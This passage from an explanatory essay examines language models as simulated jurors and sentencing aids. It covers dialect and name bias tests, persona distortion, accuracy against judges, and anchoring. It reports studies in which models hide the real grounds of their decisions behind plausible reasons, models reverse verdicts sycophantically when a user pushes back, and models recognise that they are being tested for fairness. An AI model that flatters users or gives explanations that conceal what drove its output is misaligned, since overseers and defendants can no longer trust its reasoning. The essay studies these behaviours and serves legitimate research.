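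Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel after the trial, objected that jurors bring their own experience to a case, such as what they understood at 15. They can also use jury nullification, which means acquitting someone who broke the law because they think the case should never have come to court. Jain doubted that an AI juror would consider this. A good enough predictor might predict such an acquittal if it had learned that juries in a certain county refuse to convict for a minor drug offence. But a jury's refusal is a check on the government because the government doesn't control the jurors, whereas officials would choose an AI juror, pay for it and approve its updates.

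Predicting a decision is also different from having the right people make it. If a poll could forecast an election perfectly, cancelling the election would still deprive citizens of their vote. A jury likewise gives ordinary people a share in deciding when the state may punish, and makes them answer for the result. In many American courts, a lawyer can have the judge ask each juror to confirm the verdict aloud. A company could publish its model's error rate over thousands of cases, which juries can't do. That would make the company accountable for the model's average performance, but nobody would have to declare a particular defendant guilty.

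Kennedy opposes AI jurors in criminal cases because people want and need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he also asked whether the public might accept AI as a judge of guilt after ten years of relying on it for medical advice and companionship. Defendants can already waive a jury and be tried by a judge, so some might reasonably choose an AI trial too. Their consent would mean little if the only alternatives were a plea bargain or a long wait in jail. Wider public acceptance could make an AI verdict more tolerable, but citizens would still have no part in reaching it.

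## Testing for bias against defendants and distortion of jurors

Simulated jurors can treat defendants differently for reasons unrelated to guilt, and they can misrepresent the groups they simulate. Researchers need a separate test for each problem, because a simulated jury could treat every defendant alike and still give a false picture of how young or Black jurors see a case.

### Comparing paired cases

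A paired test measures unequal treatment of defendants. The researcher gives a model two versions of a case that differ in one legally irrelevant detail, such as the defendant's dialect, and compares the verdicts. The researcher runs each version in a separate conversation with the same prompt and settings. Changing only one detail is difficult. Moving a defendant to another neighbourhood can also change how likely he was to be near the scene, and translating his statement into another dialect can weaken a denial.

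Suppose a researcher runs 200 pairs and gets these invented results.

| Verdict for the standard English version | Other dialect: guilty | Other dialect: not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 96 | 4 |
| Not guilty | 14 | 86 |

The change of dialect moves 14 verdicts towards guilt and 4 towards acquittal. McNemar's test uses only these 18 pairs. If dialect did not push verdicts in either direction, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is

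(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015,

where the five numbers count the ways of getting 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads. An equally large imbalance towards acquittal would have been just as surprising, so the researcher doubles the result and gets a p-value of about 0.03.

The model convicted 50% of the defendants who spoke standard English and 55% of those who spoke the dialect. A researcher who compared these rates as if they came from 400 unrelated cases would get a p-value of about 0.32 and could easily miss the effect. The two rates could even be identical when the dialect affects verdicts. For example, if the dialect counted against people accused of robbery and in favour of people accused of fraud, nine verdicts might change in each direction. The conviction rates would then be equal, although 18 verdicts differed between the versions. McNemar's test would not detect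 these changes either, because it detects only an overall lean in one direction. Researchers should therefore also report the total number of changed verdicts, broken down by type of case, and how often the verdict changes when the model judges an identical case twice.

### Dialect in an invented trial

The best-known test for dialect bias is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race in the prompts. Some tweets were paired by meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and a version beginning "I am so happy". Others were unrelated, which is more realistic but allows differences in topic to affect the result.

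In one experiment, each prompt presented a tweet as a statement by someone accused of an unspecified crime and gave no other evidence. Across the paired and unpaired tweets, the models chose to convict for 68.7% of the statements in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. In another experiment, the prompt said the speaker had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the statements in African American English and 22.8% of those in standard English.

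An earlier version of the article, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), explains that the researchers got these verdicts by comparing the probabilities of words such as "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting each for how likely the model was to produce it without a statement. The conviction rates therefore don't show how often a model would convict in ordinary use, and the gap between the dialects is more informative. A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so a model without prejudice should have treated the paired versions alike. But the experiment can't show how much dialect would matter in a case with evidence such as fingerprints or an alibi.

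Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with errors to check whether models respond badly to any unusual writing. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text could adequately explain the stereotypes about speakers of African American English. Larger models processed African American English better but had stronger negative associations with its speakers.

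Newer models still treat the dialects differently. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 35 short texts, each written in both dialects with the same content. All 19 were more likely to say that the African American English version expressed anger, by 15 percentage points on average, and less likely to call its writer hireable, by about 30 points. Eighteen were more likely to call it toxic. Törnberg did not ask the models for verdicts, but a defendant could suffer if a model reads more anger into a statement because of its dialect.

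By contrast, all 19 models were slightly more likely to call a person hireable if the person's name was associated with Black Americans, although 18 were also less likely to call that person self-disciplined. More recently, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found almost no effect of names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, assessed job applications, loan applications and emergency patients that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

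A result like this is convincing only if the method could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to the rankings of patients. Their analysis estimated an added disparity of half a position at 0.48 of a position, but it could not reliably detect the smallest disparities. They also warn that findings about names may not carry over to dialect. Törnberg's results show that a model can favour Black applicants in a test that uses names and penalise them in one that uses dialect. A test that uses only names therefore can't show that a model is unbiased when it reads a defendant's own words.

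The format of the test also matters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when the model rated matching tweets together than when it rated them separately. Most trials have one defendant, but in a joint trial like that of George and William, the robbery defendants in Harrington and Stillwell's study, the jury hears about both defendants at once. Researchers should therefore test side-by-side ratings too.

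### What direct questions miss

A model's answer when asked whether race matters to its verdict may differ from how it responds to a defendant, though asking is much simpler than preparing hundreds of pairs. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 about Black people directly, the words it associated with them most strongly included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When race was not mentioned, the words it associated most strongly with speakers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "rude".

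Training may explain the difference. Human feedback appeared to make models' associations with openly mentioned race more positive, but had no clear effect on their associations with dialect. The researchers suggest that people recognise open racism and train models to avoid it, but that models don't learn from common sets of training examples to treat the two dialects equally.

Reading the model's reasons can also miss bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests on seven models that decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. A language model suggested details that might matter, and a program added or removed each detail and applied McNemar's test to the changed decisions. The researchers called a bias unverbalised if the model's reasons cited the detail in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

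Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications, it called the debt-to-income ratio a serious problem in one version but said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so only comparing the two versions shows that religion affected the decision.

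The hidden effects did not always disadvantage the groups that usually face discrimination. In hiring, several models favoured women and Black applicants by about three to five percentage points. Similarly, the models in Sun and colleagues' mock-jury study convicted White defendants more often. Researchers who test only for bias in the expected direction would miss these effects. Some of the hidden effects may come from the rewriting, because the program occasionally produced unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia.

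A model may also recognise a paired test, especially if both versions appear together. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the candidate's name, the models always gave a tie. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also gave ties when the applications differed only in a hobby, so they may have ranked the applications equally because the qualifications were identical. The researchers disguised other comparisons by mixing applications of different quality and balancing the names across quality levels over many rankings. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. A test of verdicts could similarly mix its pairs with unrelated cases.

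The test should also use the model in the same mode as the planned application, with or without reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering reduced implicit social bias in some model families but not in others. Results from quick answers may therefore not apply when the model reasons at length about a case, and vice versa.

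### Sixty-five attributes of a criminal case

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, extended paired testing to 65 attributes. They altered the facts of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments to make 177,100 versions. Some attributes describe the defendant or the victim, such as gender, ethnicity, religion and household registration (an official record of where someone belongs). Others describe the lawyers, the judge, or procedural details such as the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. The researchers left out cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They had sixteen models, mostly small or medium-sized and released in 2024 and early 2025, act as a Chinese judge and give a sentence in months.

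The study uses three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes when the attribute does, in either direction.
- Bias is a lean in one direction, such as longer sentences for men. The researchers estimated it with a regression on the logarithm of the sentence that compares versions of the same judgment, so differences between crimes don't affect the result.
- Unequal error, which the paper calls imbalanced inaccuracy, means that the model's sentences are further from the real judge's for one group than for another.

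Suppose the real sentence was 150 months, and a model gives 100 months for a male defendant and 200 for a female one. The model is biased by 100 months, but its error is 50 months for both. If it gave 150 and 200, the bias would fall to 50 months, but the errors would be unequal.

At temperature 0, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 58.8% across 15 models, with a median of 17%. Some of this was probably chance. Raising the temperature to 1 increased one model's inconsistency from 17% to 77% with the same attributes, so the measure reflects randomness as well as unequal treatment.

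Randomness explains the bias less well. For each model, the researchers compared 96 values of the attributes with a reference value, such as female with male. At their significance threshold, about ten comparisons should have been significant by chance. The models had between 12 and 39, and 14 of the 15 had more than chance could plausibly explain. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but many use the same judgments. That makes the p-values less reliable, though this dependence is unlikely to explain 39 significant results. Unequal error was clear in 13 models and borderline in another.

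Where researchers could compare the models' biases with studies of real courts, the biases tended to be in the same direction. For example, models that responded to the defendant's gender generally gave women shorter sentences, as human decision-makers often do. The models also responded to the parties' sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments don't usually record, so they must have learned some of their biases from other sources.

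### Simulated members of real groups

None of these tests shows whether a simulated juror resembles the people it represents. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that it does. Writers on the internet seldom state their race, age or disability, so text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders. A persona prompt may therefore lead the model to imitate outsiders' ideas of the group. Models are also trained to predict the most likely text, which favours a group's most common answer over the range of its members' views.

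The researchers tested this with 3,200 people and four models from 2023, covering 16 identities. Some people answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of the group would, such as a White person answering as a Black person. Each model answered each question 100 times under a persona prompt. The researchers then used six measures, based on the words, the meaning or a five-point coding of each answer, to test whether the model's answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

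Each identity had 24 comparisons, six measures for each of four models, on a question about what life in America is like for that group. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Questions about politics gave similar results for people with impaired vision, non-binary people, women and Generation Z, but much less so for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, responding as a person with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to see crowds at the border. An outsider might expect blindness to shape someone's view of immigration policy in this way, but a blind person may be thinking about wages or family.

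The models also made groups look more uniform than they are. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. This variance compression within a group can make a small difference between groups look large. Suppose older jurors rate a defendant's guilt at 5.8 out of 10 on average and younger jurors at 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen older juror is harsher than a randomly chosen younger one about 57% of the time. If a model gives averages of 6.5 and 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the older juror is harsher almost every time. A lawyer who relied on the model would think age nearly determines how a juror votes. The ideology effects among JuryBench's simulated jurors could be exaggerated in the same way.

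Wang and colleagues tried two partial remedies. Giving the persona a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of a label, such as "Black man", usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those the groups gave themselves. But Törnberg's results show that names can carry stereotypes too. Raising the temperature made GPT-4's answers more varied, but at 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

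The researchers found little sign that the models were imitating outsiders when they judged whether a message was toxic. Rating guilt is more like that task than like writing an essay about being non-binary, so simulated jurors' ratings may be less distorted than their explanations or their speeches during deliberation. That fits Harrington and Stillwell's finding that errors varied less between groups of jurors than between models. A researcher can check this by comparing real and simulated members of each group on their average rating, the spread of their ratings and the reasons they give.

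### Faithful prediction and fair decisions

A good predictor of lay verdicts should fail some paired tests because people would fail them, even though a fair decision-maker should pass them all. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English. If jurors react the same way at trial, a model that ignores dialect will underestimate how often they convict speakers of African American English.

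The table compares three invented models with invented human verdicts on the same pairs of cases.

| | Convictions, standard English | Convictions, African American English | Effect of dialect | Error in the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 60% | +10 points | – |
| Model A | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 0 |
| Model B | 55% | 55% | 0 | −10 points |
| Model C | 50% | 75% | +25 points | +15 points |

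Model A predicts people perfectly but is unfit to judge anyone. Model B treats the two groups of defendants alike, so it could judge fairly if its verdicts were otherwise sound. It predicts people poorly, even though its overall conviction rate of 55% matches theirs if half the defendants speak each dialect. Model C is bad at both tasks, which shows that a biased model does not necessarily predict people well. Some real models may resemble Model C. The models in Hofmann and colleagues' study associated African American English with stereotypes more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people, though the study did not include a human comparison for the trial task.

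A model can also have the opposite bias from people's. Törnberg points out that employers in field experiments call back applicants with minority names less often, while all 19 models favoured Black and Arab names. Someone using these models to predict employers' decisions would get the direction of the discrimination wrong. The models may favour these names because developers tried to prevent discrimination against minorities.

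Hu and colleagues report evidence that accuracy and fairness conflict in practice: the models whose sentences were closest to those of real judges tended to be biased on more attributes. In the published results at a temperature of 0, the correlation between a model's average error and its number of significant biases is −0.70. But one model, LFM 40B, was by far the least accurate and the most erratic. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which is not significant with 14 models. Erratic answers make bias harder to detect, so a less accurate model can appear fairer than it is.

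The level of the court, one of the attributes that most often affected the models' sentences, is a clearer example. Higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so a model that predicts a longer sentence in a higher court may be using good evidence of the outcome. But a judge would not be justified in adding months because of the court's level when the facts are the same.

One model might still both give verdicts and predict people's verdicts, using a different prompt for each task. Researchers can check this by running the paired test on each prompt. The model's verdicts should not change with the defendant's dialect, but its predictions should change as much as people's verdicts do on the same pairs.

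The right correction also depends on the model's purpose. To make Model B a good predictor, a researcher would subtract 5 points from its conviction rate for speakers of standard English and add 5 for speakers of African American English, deliberately restoring people's prejudice. The forecast could help a defence lawyer decide whether to call an expert on the dialect or question prospective jurors about it, though a prosecutor could use it to exploit the prejudice. To use the model for making decisions instead, a researcher could have it judge each statement in both dialects and average the two probabilities of guilt. The dialect of the original statement would then make no difference if the translations were accurate. But averaging does not remove other biases or make the verdict correct, and it would make the model worse at predicting jurors who respond to dialect.

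Researchers should also report accuracy separately for each group, because a model can do badly on a small group and still have a low overall error. If a model's average error is 2 points in the 90% of cases with standard English and 12 points in the rest, the overall error is only 3. For a predictor, researchers should report the signed error for each group of defendants and each group of jurors, since a model can be accurate for one and not the other.

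Equal accuracy across groups may be weak evidence that a decision-maker is unbiased, because researchers can usually compare its decisions only with past decisions by people. If those people were harsher towards one group, a model that copies them will still look equally accurate for every group. Model A makes no errors for either group of defendants when its verdicts are compared with people's.

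## Proposing sentences and drafting the reasons

After a conviction, a judge could use a language model to predict the sentence the public would want, to propose a sentence, or to write reasons for a sentence the judge has already chosen. Each task needs a different test, and only the prediction can be checked against a survey. A proposed sentence has to be lawful, proportionate to the offence and consistent with sentences in similar cases. Drafted reasons have to state what actually led the judge to the sentence, so that the defendant can challenge it on appeal.

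### Why the public's view might count

A court needs a reason to consider what sentence the public would choose, because judges aren't supposed to sentence by opinion poll. The legal scholar Paul Robinson argues that punishment should follow the community's shared intuitions of justice, a principle he calls empirical desert. *The Utility of Desert* (1997), which he wrote with the psychologist John Darley, bases this argument on the effects of following those intuitions and doesn't assume that they are correct. Most people obey the law when no police officer is watching, partly because they trust it as a guide to what is wrong. If courts keep imposing sentences that people find unjust, the law loses this moral credibility. Witnesses become less willing to come forward, and people take less notice when a legislature criminalizes a new kind of conduct. Robinson therefore thinks that even a government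 interested only in reducing crime should avoid sentences that clash with lay intuitions.

The argument works only if the intuitions are shared. Robinson and Robert Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, had people rank 24 short descriptions of wrongdoing by how much punishment each deserved. Agreement was 0.95 on a scale where 1 means everyone gave the same ranking. But people can agree that robbery is worse than burglary and still differ by years on the sentence for each. Robinson answers that once a society has fixed its most severe punishment, the ranking determines most of the other punishments, because so many degrees of blame have to fit below that maximum.

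If only the ranking matters, language models look more useful than their errors would suggest, because a model that is too harsh overall can still rank acts correctly. But the cases judges find hard are usually close together in the ranking and differ in a detail, such as a motive or an ignored warning, and models have been much less reliable on these cases.

Critics dispute both the agreement and its effects. In *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism*, Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman (2010) argue that bare descriptions of theft and assault hide disagreements that appear when a case touches people's cultural commitments, as many self-defence cases do. In seven studies reported in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) found that people agreed strongly on how to rank traditional crimes but weakly on how to punish them. They also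 found no simple link between people's willingness to obey the law and how well its punishments matched their own views.

Another objection is that shared intuitions can be unjust, and an accurate forecast of the sentence the public wants would include the public's prejudices. Robinson recognises that what people think is deserved can differ from what is deserved, but a judge who simply imposed the forecast would have no way to tell the two apart. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen object to a related proposal to treat a model's output as evidence of how the public understands a legal text. They think the proposal falsely promises to make judging more objective.

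Even someone who accepts Robinson's argument has little need for a model in the courtroom. His principle applies mainly to legislators and sentencing commissions, who set the general scale of punishments. They have time to survey real people and can decide openly which popular views to leave out.

### Closeness to the average judge

Most research on sentencing has tested models against judges rather than the public. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models with no worked examples, with a few examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own were. The researchers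 conclude that, with the right prompt, models can sentence more accurately than judges.

Lower disparity is a real merit. If one judge would give five years and another eleven for the same rape, the defendant's punishment depends on which of them happens to be sitting. But the test of accuracy rewards the models for consistency a second time. Let μ be the judges' average sentence and σ the standard deviation of their sentences, and let *m* and *s* be the same quantities for the model. The average squared distance from the judges' average is

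σ² for the judges, and (*m* − μ)² + *s*² for the model.

In an invented example, the judges' sentences average 8 years with a standard deviation of 3, and the model's average 10 years with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean squared error around the judges' average is 9 for the judges and 4.25 for the model. The model therefore counts as more accurate, although it gives almost every defendant about two years more than the average judge would. The judges' errors cancel across defendants, because a sentence of 5 years balances one of 11, while the model's errors all go in the same direction.

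The researchers know that the judges' average may not be the correct sentence. They call it a conservative benchmark and reason that a model which beats the judges by this standard must be closer to any plausible correct sentence. That follows if the model's average equals the judges' average. Otherwise, which is closer depends on the correct sentence. If the correct sentence in the invented example is 6 years, the average squared error is (8 − 6)² + 9 = 13 for the judges and (10 − 6)² + 0.25 = 16.25 for the model. The judges do better whenever the correct sentence is below about 6.8 years.

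Two cases also can't show whether a model distinguishes well between defendants, which is most of what sentencing involves. A program that recommended eight years for every rape would show no disparity. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) argues that mechanical consistency can even make the public less willing to accept an AI judge's decisions. This may well happen where people expect a judge to notice what is unusual about them.

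Real cases test this ability better. In a pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges*, Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2026) found a strong correlation between models' sentences and those that courts had imposed. The overall severity was also similar, and the models agreed with one another. This is good evidence that models can forecast sentences, which would help a defence lawyer advise a client about a plea. It is weaker evidence that models should propose sentences, because a model that has learned the courts' habits will repeat the bad ones.

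Agreement was much lower on parole. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compares Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 Israeli cases and reports agreement of 56% to 68%. A coin toss would agree with a yes-or-no decision half the time. The models consistently leaned towards rehabilitation. Agreement rates can't show whether that is a fault, because it depends on what parole is for.

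### Following precedent and ignoring sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether GPT-4o responds to the things that ought to affect a legal decision. They reused an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant, a military commander, had supplied an army that attacked civilians. The legal dispute was whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Half the judges received a precedent without this requirement, which supported the conviction, and half received one with it, which supported reversal.

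The experiment also varied how sympathetic the defendant was, which has no bearing on what "aiding" means. In one version, the defendant deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, the defendant showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same materials to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The rates for the judges and students are calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report, so they may be off by a percentage point.

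| Precedent and defendant | GPT-4o | Federal judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction, sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Supports conviction, unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Supports reversal, sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Supports reversal, unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction 22 percentage points less often when the precedent supported reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The students showed the same pattern more strongly. The judges, by contrast, showed no significant response to precedent, but upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant 93% of the time and that of the sympathetic one 56% of the time. There were only about eight judges per version, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

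Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that GPT-4o was the better judge, because the same reasoning would make law students better judges than experienced professionals. They suggest that good judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result, and that GPT-4o learned the official account of how judges decide. They assume that judges decide differently from students because judges are more skilled, but experience could also give judges the confidence to indulge a preference that the law tells them to ignore. Posner and Saran concede that no objective standard exists for deciding who did better.

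Many legal systems let a judge reduce a sentence for genuine remorse, so the details that GPT-4o rightly ignored when interpreting a statute would become relevant at sentencing. A model that disregarded them there would be making a mistake. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would make it, because nobody asked it to propose a sentence.

GPT-4o also predicted the judges' decisions poorly. When Posner and Saran asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it predicted 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. It therefore missed both the large effect of sympathy and the judges' unanimity when the defendant was unsympathetic and precedent favored conviction. Telling it that sympathy influences real judges did not help, as it mentioned the defendant's good works and then dismissed them.

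Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', though not always close to either. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges by about 60. Unlike GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents. But those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so a difference between the models is a more likely explanation.

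### Victims and status

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (March 2026), Liu tested five models for two biases that can affect sentencing: a tendency to see victims as morally better people than they would otherwise seem, and the influence of prestige. Each model answered each version of the questions about ten times in separate conversations, and Liu compared the results with published findings on people.

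In the simplest vignette, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. People rate the student's character about 0.5 points higher on a 9-point scale when she is a victim, and the models rate it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher. People also rate a sexual assault victim 0.9 points lower if the victim had at first consented to intimacy. Liu reports that no model showed this penalty, but the evidence is thin. Only the two ChatGPT models rated both kinds of victim, and they gave both the maximum score of 9.0, so the test couldn't detect whether they respected one slightly less.

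In one of the prestige tests, the defendant who steals from patients is either a doctor or a receptionist. In earlier research, people gave defendants in high-prestige jobs sentences about eight months longer.

| Model | Receptionist | Doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years | +2 months |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years | −1 month |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years | +13 months |
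| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years | −3 months |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. With ten runs per version, the small differences could be due to chance. A longer sentence for the doctor also isn't clearly a bias, since patients trust doctors more and many courts treat a theft as more serious when it involves a breach of trust. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) found that two open models' sentences for theft varied with the defendant's gender and with whether the defendant had children. This raises a similar difficulty, because some courts may properly take account of dependent children. Researchers therefore have to say which legal system a model is supposed to follow before they can call a difference a bias.

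The choice of model affected the receptionist's sentence more than prestige affected any defendant's. Gemini's average sentence for the same theft was nearly twice DeepSeek's. If courts in neighbouring towns used different models, defendants' sentences would depend partly on which town tried them, even if each model were consistent.

In another vignette, an expert from Yale or Ohio State University testified about a defendant's mental state. The witness's university changed the models' average rating of the likelihood of a death sentence by at most 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 for people. But individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9, so a defendant whose case the court ran only once could still receive a rating far from the average.

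### The "very persuadable" judges

In June 2026, The Irish Times reported that AI judges can be "very persuadable", a phrase from Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University (*Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*, 2026). Scottish Legal News identified the research as his work with the computer scientist David Lillis (*Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, 2026). Suttle and Lillis give a longer version in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026).

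A judge has to be open to argument, or hearing the parties would be pointless. But a case shouldn't turn on who hired the better lawyer. To measure this, Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups of other or identical models then decided the cases, each time reading one argument per side from two different advocates. For any pair of advocates,

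persuadability = |wins for the first − wins for the second| / (2 × number of trials).

Because each advocate was randomly assigned a side, a judge whose decisions did not depend on the advocate would score about 0. If one advocate won 75 of 100 trials, the score would be 50 / 200 = 0.25. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of trials on average, depending on the judge. In each judge's most unequal pairing, it won between 63% and 90%.

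A low score can also mean that a judge doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but its verdict changed in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties. Even for the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% of verdicts depended on which side came first.

No human judges took part, so these results don't show that models are easier to persuade than humans. The cases were also chosen for their difficulty, so skilled advocacy could make more difference than it would in a routine sentencing. Some of the effect may be legitimate. In all eight comparisons, an advocate model that had seen the real lawyers' arguments beat a copy of itself that had not, though by small margins. The model judges were therefore responding partly to legal content, but a defendant with a weak lawyer is still worse off.

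A further experiment is relevant to judges who discuss a sentence with a chatbot. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, reached the opposite decision in 11% of trials when it was given the case and the argument together in a new conversation. It switched in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to switch when the argument came as a reply, so the problem depends on the model. If a chatbot changes its proposed sentence after a judge objects, the judge may mistake sycophancy for confirmation that the objection was right.

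### Reasons that don't explain the sentence

A model's explanation for a sentence it proposes can be persuasive without describing what produced that sentence. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does describe this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested faithfulness by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. More recently, Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4 rarely mentioned the religion that had changed its decisions.

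The same thing can happen with legal decisions. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of as a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its answers, although the article is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. None of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned sympathy. Suttle and Lillis noticed a more obvious mismatch, with models occasionally naming one party as the winner after reasoning that favoured the other.

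Human judges don't always disclose their true grounds either. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment also never mentioned sympathy, and three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite decision from the one they recorded. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's 100 answers. So the case against generated reasons has to be that reasons serve as a check on judges, and a model can weaken that check.

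Writing out the reasons for a sentence is a check on the judge partly because it takes effort. A judge who has settled on six years but can't find a respectable reason for more than four has learned that six may be too long. A model will rarely have that difficulty. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction according to several legal philosophies in turn. It upheld the conviction every time and changed only the justification, citing legal rules under one philosophy and the realities of modern warfare under another. A judge who asked a model for reasons would probably get equally good ones for six years or for four.

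If the judge has already chosen the sentence, even a perfectly faithful model can't give the judge's reasons unless the judge supplies them. Given a short instruction such as "robbery, previous convictions, three years", the model fills in considerations that usually appear in such judgments. The draft might include the defendant's youth as a factor when the judge hadn't considered it, and an appeal court would then review reasons that weren't the judge's. The safest method is for the judge to list the findings, the aggravating and mitigating factors and the weight of each, and to delete anything the model adds, but making that list is most of the work of writing the reasons.

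Paired tests like those for bias can show a court which facts affect a model's proposals, but they can't reveal the judge's own motives.

### The draft as an anchor

A judge who reads a proposed sentence first may stay close to it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. The best-known demonstration, which Liu cites as a warning about human sentencing, is by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006). German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled dice to determine how many months the prosecutor demanded. The dice were secretly loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 gave sentences averaging 5.28 months, and those who rolled 9 averaged 7.81 months.

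The strength of an anchor is the change in the sentence divided by the change in the proposal, which here is (7.81 − 5.28) / (9 − 3) = 0.42. If a model's draft had the same influence, a proposal two years too long would add about ten months to the final sentence. This is only an illustration, since a shoplifting vignette differs greatly from a serious case. A draft could have less influence than the dice because the judge knows the whole file, or more because it comes with arguments.

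A judge who has seen few cases of a certain offence might be right to move towards the proposal of a model that has learned from thousands. But a judge who was only taking good advice would resist bad proposals. To test for anchoring, researchers could therefore give judges the same file with randomly varied proposals and measure how much their sentences vary with them.

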